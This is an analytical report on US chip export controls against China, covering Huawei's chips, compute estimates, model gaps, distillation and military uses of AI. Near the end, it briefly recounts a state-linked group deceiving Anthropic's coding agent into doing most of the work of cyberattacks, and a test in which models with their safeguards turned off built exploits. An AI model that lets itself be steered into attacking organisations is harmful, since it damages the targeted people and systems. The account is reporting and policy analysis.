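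Congress created the commission to look for security risks in trade with China, so its support for controls is expected. But Huawei's published plans support the finding that Chinese chips trail, and the company admits that it cannot make enough chips for its domestic customers. The commission's explanation of the gap is harder to prove, because Chinese chips would also have trailed Nvidia's for some years without controls.

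### Using more chips and more electricity

Huawei makes up for weaker chips by connecting more of them. City News Service's *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up* (2026) reports that customers have installed more than 1,000 of its "super-nodes" with 910C chips. The best-known model is the CloudMatrix 384. In April 2025 the research firm SemiAnalysis compared it with the GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 Nvidia Blackwell chips:

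| | CloudMatrix 384 | GB200 NVL72 | Huawei's figure relative to Nvidia's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 384 | 72 | 5.3 times |
| 16-bit speed (petaFLOPS) | 300 | 180 | 1.7 times |
| Memory (terabytes) | 49 | 14 | 3.6 times |
| Power (kilowatts) | 559 | 145 | 3.9 times |

The Huawei system is faster, but it uses 2.3 times as much electricity for each operation. An Nvidia installation of the same speed would draw about 240 kilowatts, 320 less than Huawei's. At 8 cents a kilowatt-hour, that difference would cost Huawei's customer about $220,000 a year. The Financial Times reported a price of about $8 million for the Huawei system and $3 million for Nvidia's, so the extra electricity is a minor expense next to the hardware.

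China can supply the power. If 1.5 million chips each used as much as a 910C and its share of the surrounding equipment, they would need about 2.2 gigawatts, and China added more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024. Chips are scarcer, and this design uses many of them. It takes more than three 910Cs to replace each Blackwell chip, and each 910C contains two large dies and 128 gigabytes of memory that China has trouble making.

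Huawei's next system takes the approach further. The full Atlas 950 SuperPoD has 8,192 chips in 160 cabinets and performs 8 × 10^18 operations a second at 8-bit precision, which about 1,600 B300s could match. The version Huawei showed in July 2026 had only 1,024 chips. Tom's Hardware suspects that short supply or the work of rewriting software is holding back the full system.

### Which models use Chinese chips

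Chinese developers run models on Huawei's chips more readily than they train models on them. DeepSeek released its V4 model in April 2026 after adapting it to Ascend chips and Huawei's programming software. DeepSeek gave Huawei early access so that engineers could prepare, but did not offer it to Nvidia or AMD. Alibaba and Tencent put the model on their cloud services within hours of its release. V4 uses only a small part of its parameters for each token, which suits chips with plenty of memory but modest computing power.

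Huawei's researchers reported in 2025 that they had also trained a model on Ascend chips. It had 718 billion parameters, and the training used about 6,000 chips at 30 per cent of their peak speed. However, Huawei wanted to prove that its product worked, and other developers have been slower to rely on it. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had failed to complete a training run on Ascend chips, despite on-site help from Huawei's engineers, and had gone back to Nvidia's. Huawei expects many Chinese developers to begin training on the 950DT in 2027, which implies that most have not done so yet.

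A recent study of numerical patterns in the published weights of leading Chinese models also found signs of training on Nvidia's banned Blackwell chips, according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China*. American officials had already accused DeepSeek and another developer, Moonshot AI, of using Blackwells. Such patterns are indirect evidence and cannot show whether a developer smuggled the chips or rented them abroad, which may have been legal.

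### Beijing's restrictions on American chips

China's government has its own reasons to keep Nvidia out. In July 2025 Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, said on television that the United States would sell China its "fourth best" chips so that Chinese developers would depend on American technology. Senior Chinese officials found this insulting, according to World Journal. Regulators privately told companies to stop buying from Nvidia and publicly questioned the security of its products. Deputy Prime Minister Ding Xuexiang reportedly warned large users of AI that anyone who refused Chinese chips was a traitor.

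The government also has formal rules on which chips can be used. In December 2023 it published a list of "safe and reliable" processors for official computers, all of them Chinese designs. Reuters reported in November 2025 that new data centres with state funding could use only Chinese AI chips, and that projects less than 30 per cent complete had to remove foreign ones. According to the Russian website MForum.ru, local authorities refund up to half the electricity costs of data centres that use Chinese chips, which offsets much of the cost of the extra power that Huawei's systems need.

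Beijing treats private companies more flexibly. In July 2026 officials told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training but should prefer Chinese chips for running models, as CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* reports, citing The Information. Total approvals might come to fewer than 200,000 chips, a third of the number waiting in Hong Kong. Allowing H200s for training makes sense for Beijing because Huawei's chips are weakest in training.

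This policy has raised prices for buyers. By the end of October a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan ($900,000) on the unofficial market in mainland China, about three times the price a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have also ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker Nvidia product that needs no American licence. They probably would not have ordered so many if they had enough good Chinese chips.

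### Whether sales would keep China dependent

Jensen Huang has long argued that the controls help China more than they hurt it. They give Huawei a protected home market and lead Chinese programmers to stop writing for CUDA, the software that ties them to Nvidia's hardware. Huang said in April 2026 that "to concede that market" would be "a disservice to our country" (Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026)). A report described in Hale's *US export controls actually helped China iron out tech supply chain 'chokepoints'* (2026) also found that Chinese companies had benefited from the restrictions.

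Huawei expects about $12 billion in revenue from AI chips in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025. DeepSeek's work on its V4 model also made Huawei's software more useful to other users. Huawei is looking for customers in countries such as Malaysia and Egypt, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026), but it can hardly export much while it cannot meet demand in China.

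China decided to build its own chip industry long before the controls of 2022. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) dates China's national semiconductor policy to 2014, and Huawei announced the first Ascend chips in October 2018, seven months before the United States put the company on the Entity List. Beijing kept the policy even though Nvidia could sell freely in China until 2022. The controls gave Chinese companies a stronger reason to buy the domestic chips that the government already wanted them to buy.

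In the short term, Huawei's shortage of chips also weakens Huang's argument for selling Nvidia chips in China, which depends on each one taking a sale from a Chinese company. Huawei now sells everything it can make, and the price of the 950PR has reportedly risen by about 20 per cent. An extra H200 therefore adds to China's computing power and takes few sales from Huawei. The 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong have a combined TPP of about 9.5 billion, or 60 to 90 per cent of the TPP of Huawei's planned output for 2026, depending on how many of its older chips have two dies.

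Liang expects production capacity to be the main limit on Chinese AI chips from 2026 to 2028 and to ease considerably within five years. If Huawei then has chips to spare, Nvidia's sales would compete directly with Huawei's, and the argument for selling would be stronger. But by then Chinese developers will have had several more years to move their software away from CUDA, and Beijing could still refuse the imports, as it does now.

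The argument that selling chips to China keeps it dependent on American suppliers does not apply to the machines that make chips. A Chinese company that buys an H200 has to return to Nvidia for the next generation, but a factory that buys a lithography machine can use it to make Huawei's chips for many years. A government that accepted the argument could therefore consistently allow chip sales and forbid machine sales. It would then need the Netherlands and Japan to keep refusing to sell the machines, while American companies earned money in a market that Dutch and Japanese toolmakers had been asked to give up.

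## Whether the controls slow military AI

Export controls slow military AI only if they leave China with less computing power than it would otherwise have, the shortage delays China's best models, and the delay makes some military system weaker. Researchers have measured China's computing power and its models many times, but nobody has publicly measured the military effect.

### How much computing power China has

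Researchers usually measure AI computing power in H100-equivalents, based on 8-bit speed. Using customs records and production data, Epoch AI estimates that about 72 per cent of the computing power of the world's AI chips has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10 per cent to China, including the chips China made itself. According to Banyan Hill's investment newsletter *Chart of the Week*, which uses the same data, China received 18 per cent of the chips by number, but they were weaker on average. The newsletter also reports that the American share was 60 to 63 per cent a year from 2022 to 2024 and reached 78 per cent in the first half of 2026.

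Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) combines chip sales, company accounts and analysts' estimates, and puts Chinese companies' share of the world's AI computing power at just over 5 per cent at the end of 2025. Google alone had about 25 per cent, or 5 million H100-equivalents, so Chinese companies had a little over 1 million. The estimate excludes smuggled chips and those that Chinese companies rent abroad.

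ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* tries to include everything and arrives at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. Its author, Aqib Zakaria, added up legal imports, smuggled chips, domestic production and rented capacity, and is confident only of the order of magnitude. In a second ChinaTalk article, Nick Corvino started from the work that Chinese users and developers need done:

Running models: 237,000 in constant use ÷ 55% utilisation = about 431,000

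Training: about 128,000

Total: 559,000 ÷ 20% of all chips in use = about 2.8 million

The two men did not compare numbers until they had finished, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because Corvino's last step is largely a guess. He puts the share of chips in use at 10 to 30 per cent, which would give 5.6 million at 10 per cent and 1.9 million at 30 per cent.

The size of the American lead also depends on the measure. Epoch AI's customs data imply a ratio of about 7 to 1, while *China’s AI runs on American chips*, from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, gives 16 to 1. Heffernan's *United States vs China* (2026) attributes the 16 to 1 figure to the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, and describes it as an advantage in computing power for training. Outsiders may miss some Chinese sites, and the Federal Reserve (2026) treats its count of Chinese clusters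 as a lower bound. But rated speed overstates what Chinese chips achieve in practice, because their software is "bug-prone, poorly-documented, and unstable", according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*.

Individual data centres are easier to compare. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* uses satellite images, a model of cooling equipment and company statements to estimate that a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia has a capacity of about 81,000 H100-equivalents. That is 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. The largest site in August 2024 had about the same capacity as Horinger has now, and Epoch AI finds that the capacity of the world's largest site has doubled every seven months since.

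The controls may explain only part of this gap, because Chinese companies also have less money. Heffernan cites a Goldman Sachs projection that the big American cloud companies will invest about $764 billion in 2026, compared with about $102 billion for their Chinese counterparts. That is a ratio of 7.5, close to Epoch AI's ratio for computing power, so the difference in spending could explain the whole gap. But Chinese companies might spend more if they could buy better chips. Epoch AI's data start in 2022, the year the AI chip controls began, so the gap can't be compared with an earlier period.

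Buyers' behaviour is better evidence. When Malaysia began requiring permits to export AI chips, Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80 per cent, according to 80,000 Hours. In 2025 four Chinese engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia, where they had rented about 300 Nvidia servers. They carried their training data in suitcases that each held 15 hard drives, because sending it over the internet could have taken months. A company that could freely buy the same servers at home would have little reason to do this. The controls have almost certainly reduced China's computing power, but nobody knows by how much.

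### How far Chinese models trail

Analysts usually measure the gap between American and Chinese models as the time since an American model first matched the best Chinese model's current score. Epoch AI publishes an index that combines many tests. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* and NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* describe tests run by government institutes in the United States and Britain. Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment* cites a Norwegian defence researcher, Havard Tveit Ihle, and ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* gives an estimate from December 2026.

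| Estimate | Models or tests covered | Chinese lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Index of many tests, since 2023 | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| Tveit Ihle, 2026 | Tests with published questions | 4 to 6 months |
| Tveit Ihle, 2026 | Tests with secret questions | 8 to 10 months |
| UK AI Security Institute, 2026 | Leading Chinese open models | 4 to 7 months |
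| ChinaTalk, December 2026 | Chinese AI overall | 6 to 7 months |

Developers can train a model, perhaps unintentionally, to do well on public test questions. Secret questions are therefore a better guide, and results on them suggest that the true gap is closer to eight months than four. DeepSeek has conceded that its V4 model trails the leaders. McGuire points out in *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* that DeepSeek's technical paper compares V4 with American models that were about half a year old.

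Observers disagree about whether the gap is growing. The American institute found that it was widening, while the British one found that it had narrowed from a range of six to ten months in 2025. The research firm Artificial Analysis found that it was steady. In *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) expects that it could reach nine months.

Much smaller gaps appear in reports that use percentages. Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero* (2026) quotes Stanford University's finding that the gap has "effectively closed", with an American lead of 2.7 per cent in March. The figure comes from Arena, a website where people choose between two models' answers. The top American model had 1,503 points and the top Chinese one 1,464. As with chess ratings, the zero point of this scale is arbitrary, so a percentage difference means little.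 The 39 points can be turned into something more useful, the chance that a person prefers the American answer:

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−39/400)) = about 56 per cent

That is a modest lead, but Arena measures what people like, which is a poor guide to how a model performs on long technical tasks. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* describes a similar result from October on LiveBench, where DeepSeek scored 81.1 and the leading model from Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, scored 83.4. If the maximum is 100, DeepSeek lost about 14 per cent more points than Anthropic's model.

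A developer's choice of tests can also make its model look stronger. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a very large open model, with results on 35 tests. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them but the stronger Claude Fable 5 on only 12. Qian observes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that evaluations over the past year have consistently put Chinese models behind, even while commentators described them as catching up.

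### What computing power does for a model

The Institute for Progress estimated that a 16-fold advantage in training compute should put American models about 13 months ahead, roughly twice the lead they have. If every doubling counts equally, its estimate implies this rule:

lead in months = 13 × log₂(American compute ÷ Chinese compute) ÷ 4

A factor of sixteen is four doublings, so each doubling of China's computing power would cut the lead by about three and a quarter months. This rate gives a rough estimate of what a policy could achieve. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* warns that selling China three million H200s in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029. The table starts from ChinaTalk's figure of 2.8 million H100-equivalents and compares such a sale with two smaller changes.

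| Change | Effect on China's computing power | Effect on the American lead |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing admits the 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong | 21 per cent more | About 1 month shorter |
| China loses its estimated 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents | 24 per cent less | About 1 month longer |
| The United States sells three million H200s | About twice as much | About 3½ months shorter |

So even large changes in chip supply would move the lead by months, not years.

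The rule describes an average, and individual models depart from it widely. Epoch AI estimates that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, used about 5 × 10^26 operations to train Grok 4, which it released in July 2025. A version of Alibaba's Qwen3 released the same month took about 4.8 × 10^24, roughly a hundredth as many. Grok 4 scored 147.4 on Epoch AI's index and Qwen3 scored 145.3, with overlapping margins of error. The training figure for Grok 4 is speculative, but it would have to be wrong by a very large factor to close the gap in operations between the two models.

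One reason is that these figures leave out the experiments developers run before the final training run. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined. A developer following others can skip many of the experiments that failed. Chinese developers have also found more efficient methods, such as DeepSeek's way of reducing the memory a model needs while it reads a long text. But DeepSeek published that method, so American companies can use it on more chips.

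Distillation saves even more. The developer sends a stronger model large numbers of questions, records its answers and reasoning, and trains a new model to imitate them. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* describes a small DeepSeek model whose score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 per cent after training on 800,000 examples from a larger DeepSeek model. American developers now use more than half their computing power for reinforcement learning. A company that distils the finished model gets many of the solutions found this way without spending computing power on the failed attempts.

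Anthropic reported in September that five Chinese firms had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months. The Institute for Progress estimates that distillation closes about half the gap and is worth as much as four times the chips. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese developers would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow American ones, but that figure also covers published research, stolen secrets and other ways of learning from the leader.

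Kyle Chan told a committee of the US House of Representatives in April 2026 that distillation can improve a model only to a limited extent, and that American researchers recognise genuine innovations in Chinese papers. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, has banned its AI division from distilling other companies' models. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* gives two reported reasons for the ban: fear of the White House and a belief that a company that copies Claude can keep catching up but will struggle to get ahead.

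In the same article, a former ByteDance researcher said that shortages of chips and good data had led some Chinese developers to distil Claude "just to be fast". This suggests that chip controls work as intended at first and then push developers towards a substitute that the controls do not cover.

Others in China play down the shortage. A Huawei executive has claimed that domestic chip firms have largely overcome the American limits, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*, although Huawei cannot meet its own customers' demand. The delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese accelerators. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines whether that is technically plausible. If Meituan's claim is true, it would be good evidence that Chinese chips can support large training runs.

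American companies have recently made distillation harder. They are closing a loophole that exposed their models' reasoning, and Anthropic now charges for suspicious requests that its models refuse. Anthropic says its measures have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent, though the effect may not last. If the gap widens in 2027 while China's chip supply stays about the same, that will suggest copying had been hiding much of the effect of the chip shortage.

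### What Chinese military units want from language models

The PLA buys much of its AI from civilian companies. McFaul and Bresnick studied procurement documents and found requests for systems based on models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and iFlytek, which is known for speech recognition. In August 2025 one unit asked for a DeepSeek system that could translate, extract information, answer questions, write documents, analyse flight paths and compare images. Another request was for a system that included DeepSeek and would command a group of unmanned vehicles.

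In March 2025 a unit in Anhui province wanted a cyber range, a simulated network for practising attacks and defence. The range had to work with DeepSeek and other large models and include "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". Another request was for a DeepSeek model to use with propaganda and "psychological attack" systems.

Some of these systems may never have worked or even existed, but the requests suggest that the PLA follows civilian releases closely. DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025, at most ten weeks before the Anhui notice. Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* adds evidence from dozens of Chinese papers published between 2024 and 2026. It warns that models distilled from Western ones and used for military and police work may lack the safeguards of the originals.

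McFaul and Bresnick note that commercial companies, not the government, train China's most capable models, many of them on American-designed chips. They conclude that slowing these companies would also hold back the PLA.

The link between civilian AI and military use is unusually direct because most of the leading Chinese developers publish their models' weights. A company pays once to train a model, on a cluster that may have no military customers. A military unit can then download the weights, copy them to a computer with no internet connection and adapt the model with secret data. The unit needs no contract with the developer, which may never find out. That is why BIS limits civilian buyers as well as military ones.

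But even a complete halt to Chinese development would leave the PLA with capable models, because American companies also publish model weights. OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. The model scores 139.6 on Epoch AI's index, about the same as the first version of DeepSeek-R1.

The controls may also have encouraged Chinese companies to release their models openly. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) calls it an open question whether China's approach, which includes open development, is a real preference or an adaptation to necessity. If a shortage of chips did push companies towards openness, the controls made their models easier for every army to obtain. Russian companies already build on Alibaba's models.

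### Training a model and using one

A model like Grok 4 takes an enormous cluster to train. Suppose each H100 has a peak of 10^15 operations a second and reaches 40 per cent of it. In 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, the calculation is:

Work done by one chip: 10^15 × 0.4 × 8,640,000 = 3.46 × 10^21 operations

Chips needed: 5 × 10^26 ÷ 3.46 × 10^21 = about 145,000

At $281,000 for an eight-chip server, the hardware would cost about $5 billion. Horinger would take six months to do the job if it worked as efficiently, and Colossus 2 would take less than two weeks. Training DeepSeek-V3 took 3.4 × 10^24 operations, which would require only about 1,000 H100s for 100 days.

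A trained model with 70 billion parameters fits on a single H100, and two would leave ample memory for users' conversations. The best open models are much larger. Kimi K3 fills about 1,560 gigabytes, and Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, lists a set-up with 64 or more accelerators for it, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. In Mozilla's comparison, the best open model that fits on one server is 10 points below the top score, and the best that fits on a single chip is 23 points below.

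A unit with one server therefore gives up some quality. But 64 chips would cost a few million dollars, less than a tenth of the value of the defence university's 474-node contract.

| Military task | Computing it needs | Closer to training or running? |
|---|---|---|
| Translating intercepts, summarising reports, writing propaganda | One or more servers and a downloaded model | Running |
| Recognising targets aboard a drone or missile | A small onboard chip; a server to train the model | Running |
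| Coordinating drones from a command post | Probably one server | Running |
| Finding and exploiting software flaws with AI agents | From a few servers to thousands of chips | Running, but the best model matters |
| Building a leading general-purpose model | More than 100,000 chips for months | Training |
| Simulating warheads or hypersonic flight | A supercomputer with fast 64-bit arithmetic | Neither |

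The AI chip rules barely affect the drone in this table, because its onboard chip is below every threshold. A country also needs good images of enemy equipment to train the vision model, and chip export controls do not affect those. For simulation, the older supercomputer controls are the relevant ones, and China built LineShine, a leading machine, despite them.

A delay in the best models seems most likely to matter in cyber operations. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports a joint British and American test of Kimi K3. The model had to turn 41 recent flaws in widely used browser software into working attacks. It never achieved the most serious result, running code of its choice, while the best American models did so on about 20 of the flaws. In a simulated company network, it completed the full attack once in ten attempts, compared with six or seven times for the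 strongest American models.

The testers had turned off the American models' safeguards, so an ordinary customer would have got less capable results from them. An army that has the weights of its own model can also turn off the safeguards, so the comparison is reasonable for military purposes.

China's intelligence services can also use American models directly. In September 2025 Anthropic detected cyberattacks on about thirty organisations by a group it linked to the Chinese state. The group had deceived Anthropic's coding agent into doing an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. It needed no restricted chips because it used an American company's service, but this also let Anthropic discover the campaign.

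### Whether the delay is useful

Even a lead of six to eight months could help defenders a great deal. Anthropic has reported that a preview of its most advanced model found critical flaws in every major operating system and browser. If American companies have such a model half a year before the PLA does, they can repair many of those flaws first. A lead would matter even more if AI speeds up AI research, because each month would then bring a larger improvement.

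More computing power also helps when two sides have equally good models. A side with ten times as many chips can run ten times as many agents to search for flaws, or use more computing power for each one. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes China's deficit in computing power as large and growing, and the rise in the American share of new chips supports this. Anthropic argues that the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by closing loopholes in the controls and stopping distillation. Anthropic competes with the companies it wants to restrict, but the Institute for Progress figure of 13 months without distillation falls within that range.

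Sceptics can point out that the American share of new chips rose from about 60 to 78 per cent while, by the British institute's measure, the gap between models shrank. If computing power were decisive, the gap should have grown. Robert Lea, the Bloomberg Intelligence analyst behind the LiveBench comparison, credits Chinese expertise and skill in adapting models to the available hardware, and thinks this could weaken the effect of the controls. Another observer told DW that the chip limits had forced Chinese developers to be "more creative and efficient".

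The sceptical case is even stronger for military use. Most of the tasks in the table need only a downloaded model and a few chips, which the PLA can get from resellers or domestic suppliers. Getting a new model six months late also harms an army only if it was ready to use the model sooner, and a unit still learning to use last year's model is not ready. On this view, the controls mostly restrict Chinese companies, while the PLA's practical problems are data, training and trust in the software.

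Neither side can prove its case without knowing what China would have achieved with free access to American chips since 2022. If the gap narrows, a supporter can say that it would have closed altogether without the controls. If it widens, a sceptic can credit American spending. The rule of thumb for computing power shows how much depends on the assumption:

| Assumption about China without controls | American advantage in computing power | Delay due to the controls |
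|---|---|---|
| Same budget, and as much computing power per dollar as American companies get | 7.5 times instead of 16 | About 3½ months |
| The same, with twice the budget | 3.75 times instead of 16 | About 7 months |
| Same purchases as now | 16 times | None |

If distillation closes about half of any gap, the first two results fall to about 2 and 3.5 months. These figures are only illustrative, but they suggest that the controls account for at most part of the present gap, and that anyone who claims a delay of several years needs to explain where the rest would come from.

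Licensed H200 sales might have helped show whether the controls slow Chinese AI, since researchers could have compared Chinese models before and after a sudden increase in supply. Beijing prevented that comparison by keeping most of the chips out. Even a clear answer about civilian models would not settle whether the controls slow military AI, because outsiders cannot test the PLA's systems.

### What the controls cost

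American companies have lost sales. In the quarter that ended in July 2025, Nvidia's H20 revenue fell by $4 billion and it sold none of these chips in China, according to Geopolitechs. It sold about $650 million worth to customers elsewhere. The damage to the whole company was small. Nvidia's revenue from data-centre computing fell by 1 per cent from the previous quarter and was 50 per cent higher than a year earlier.

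While chips are scarce, those that can't be sold to China usually go to another buyer. Amazon says it will not have enough computing power to meet demand this year or next. Losing sales to China would hurt chipmakers more in a weaker market. Nvidia says the controls have effectively shut it out of China's AI data centres, according to AsiaOne.

China has also retaliated with its own export controls. In December 2024, a day after the United States restricted exports of memory chips, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. These materials are used in chips, infrared optics and ammunition. In October 2025, shortly after BIS extended the Entity List to companies owned by organisations already on it, China announced broad controls on rare earths. The two governments then suspended the Entity List extension and the rare earth controls.

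China is well placed to do this again. In *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) rate China as dominant in critical raw materials, much as the United States and its allies are in chips. American weapons makers need rare earths for motors, sensors and guidance systems, so escalation could slow American military production as well as Chinese AI.

The controls also burden allies. The United States has asked Dutch and Japanese toolmakers to give up sales in China, and its rules require data centres in friendly countries to investigate their customers. The June 2026 licence requirement for advanced models disrupted allies more sharply. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched off its two most advanced models for everyone. Woodward and Rogoyski report that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access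 without warning.

They advise other governments to protect themselves through measures such as keeping open models in reserve. Many of the best open models are Chinese, so American controls could give Chinese developers new users in allied countries.
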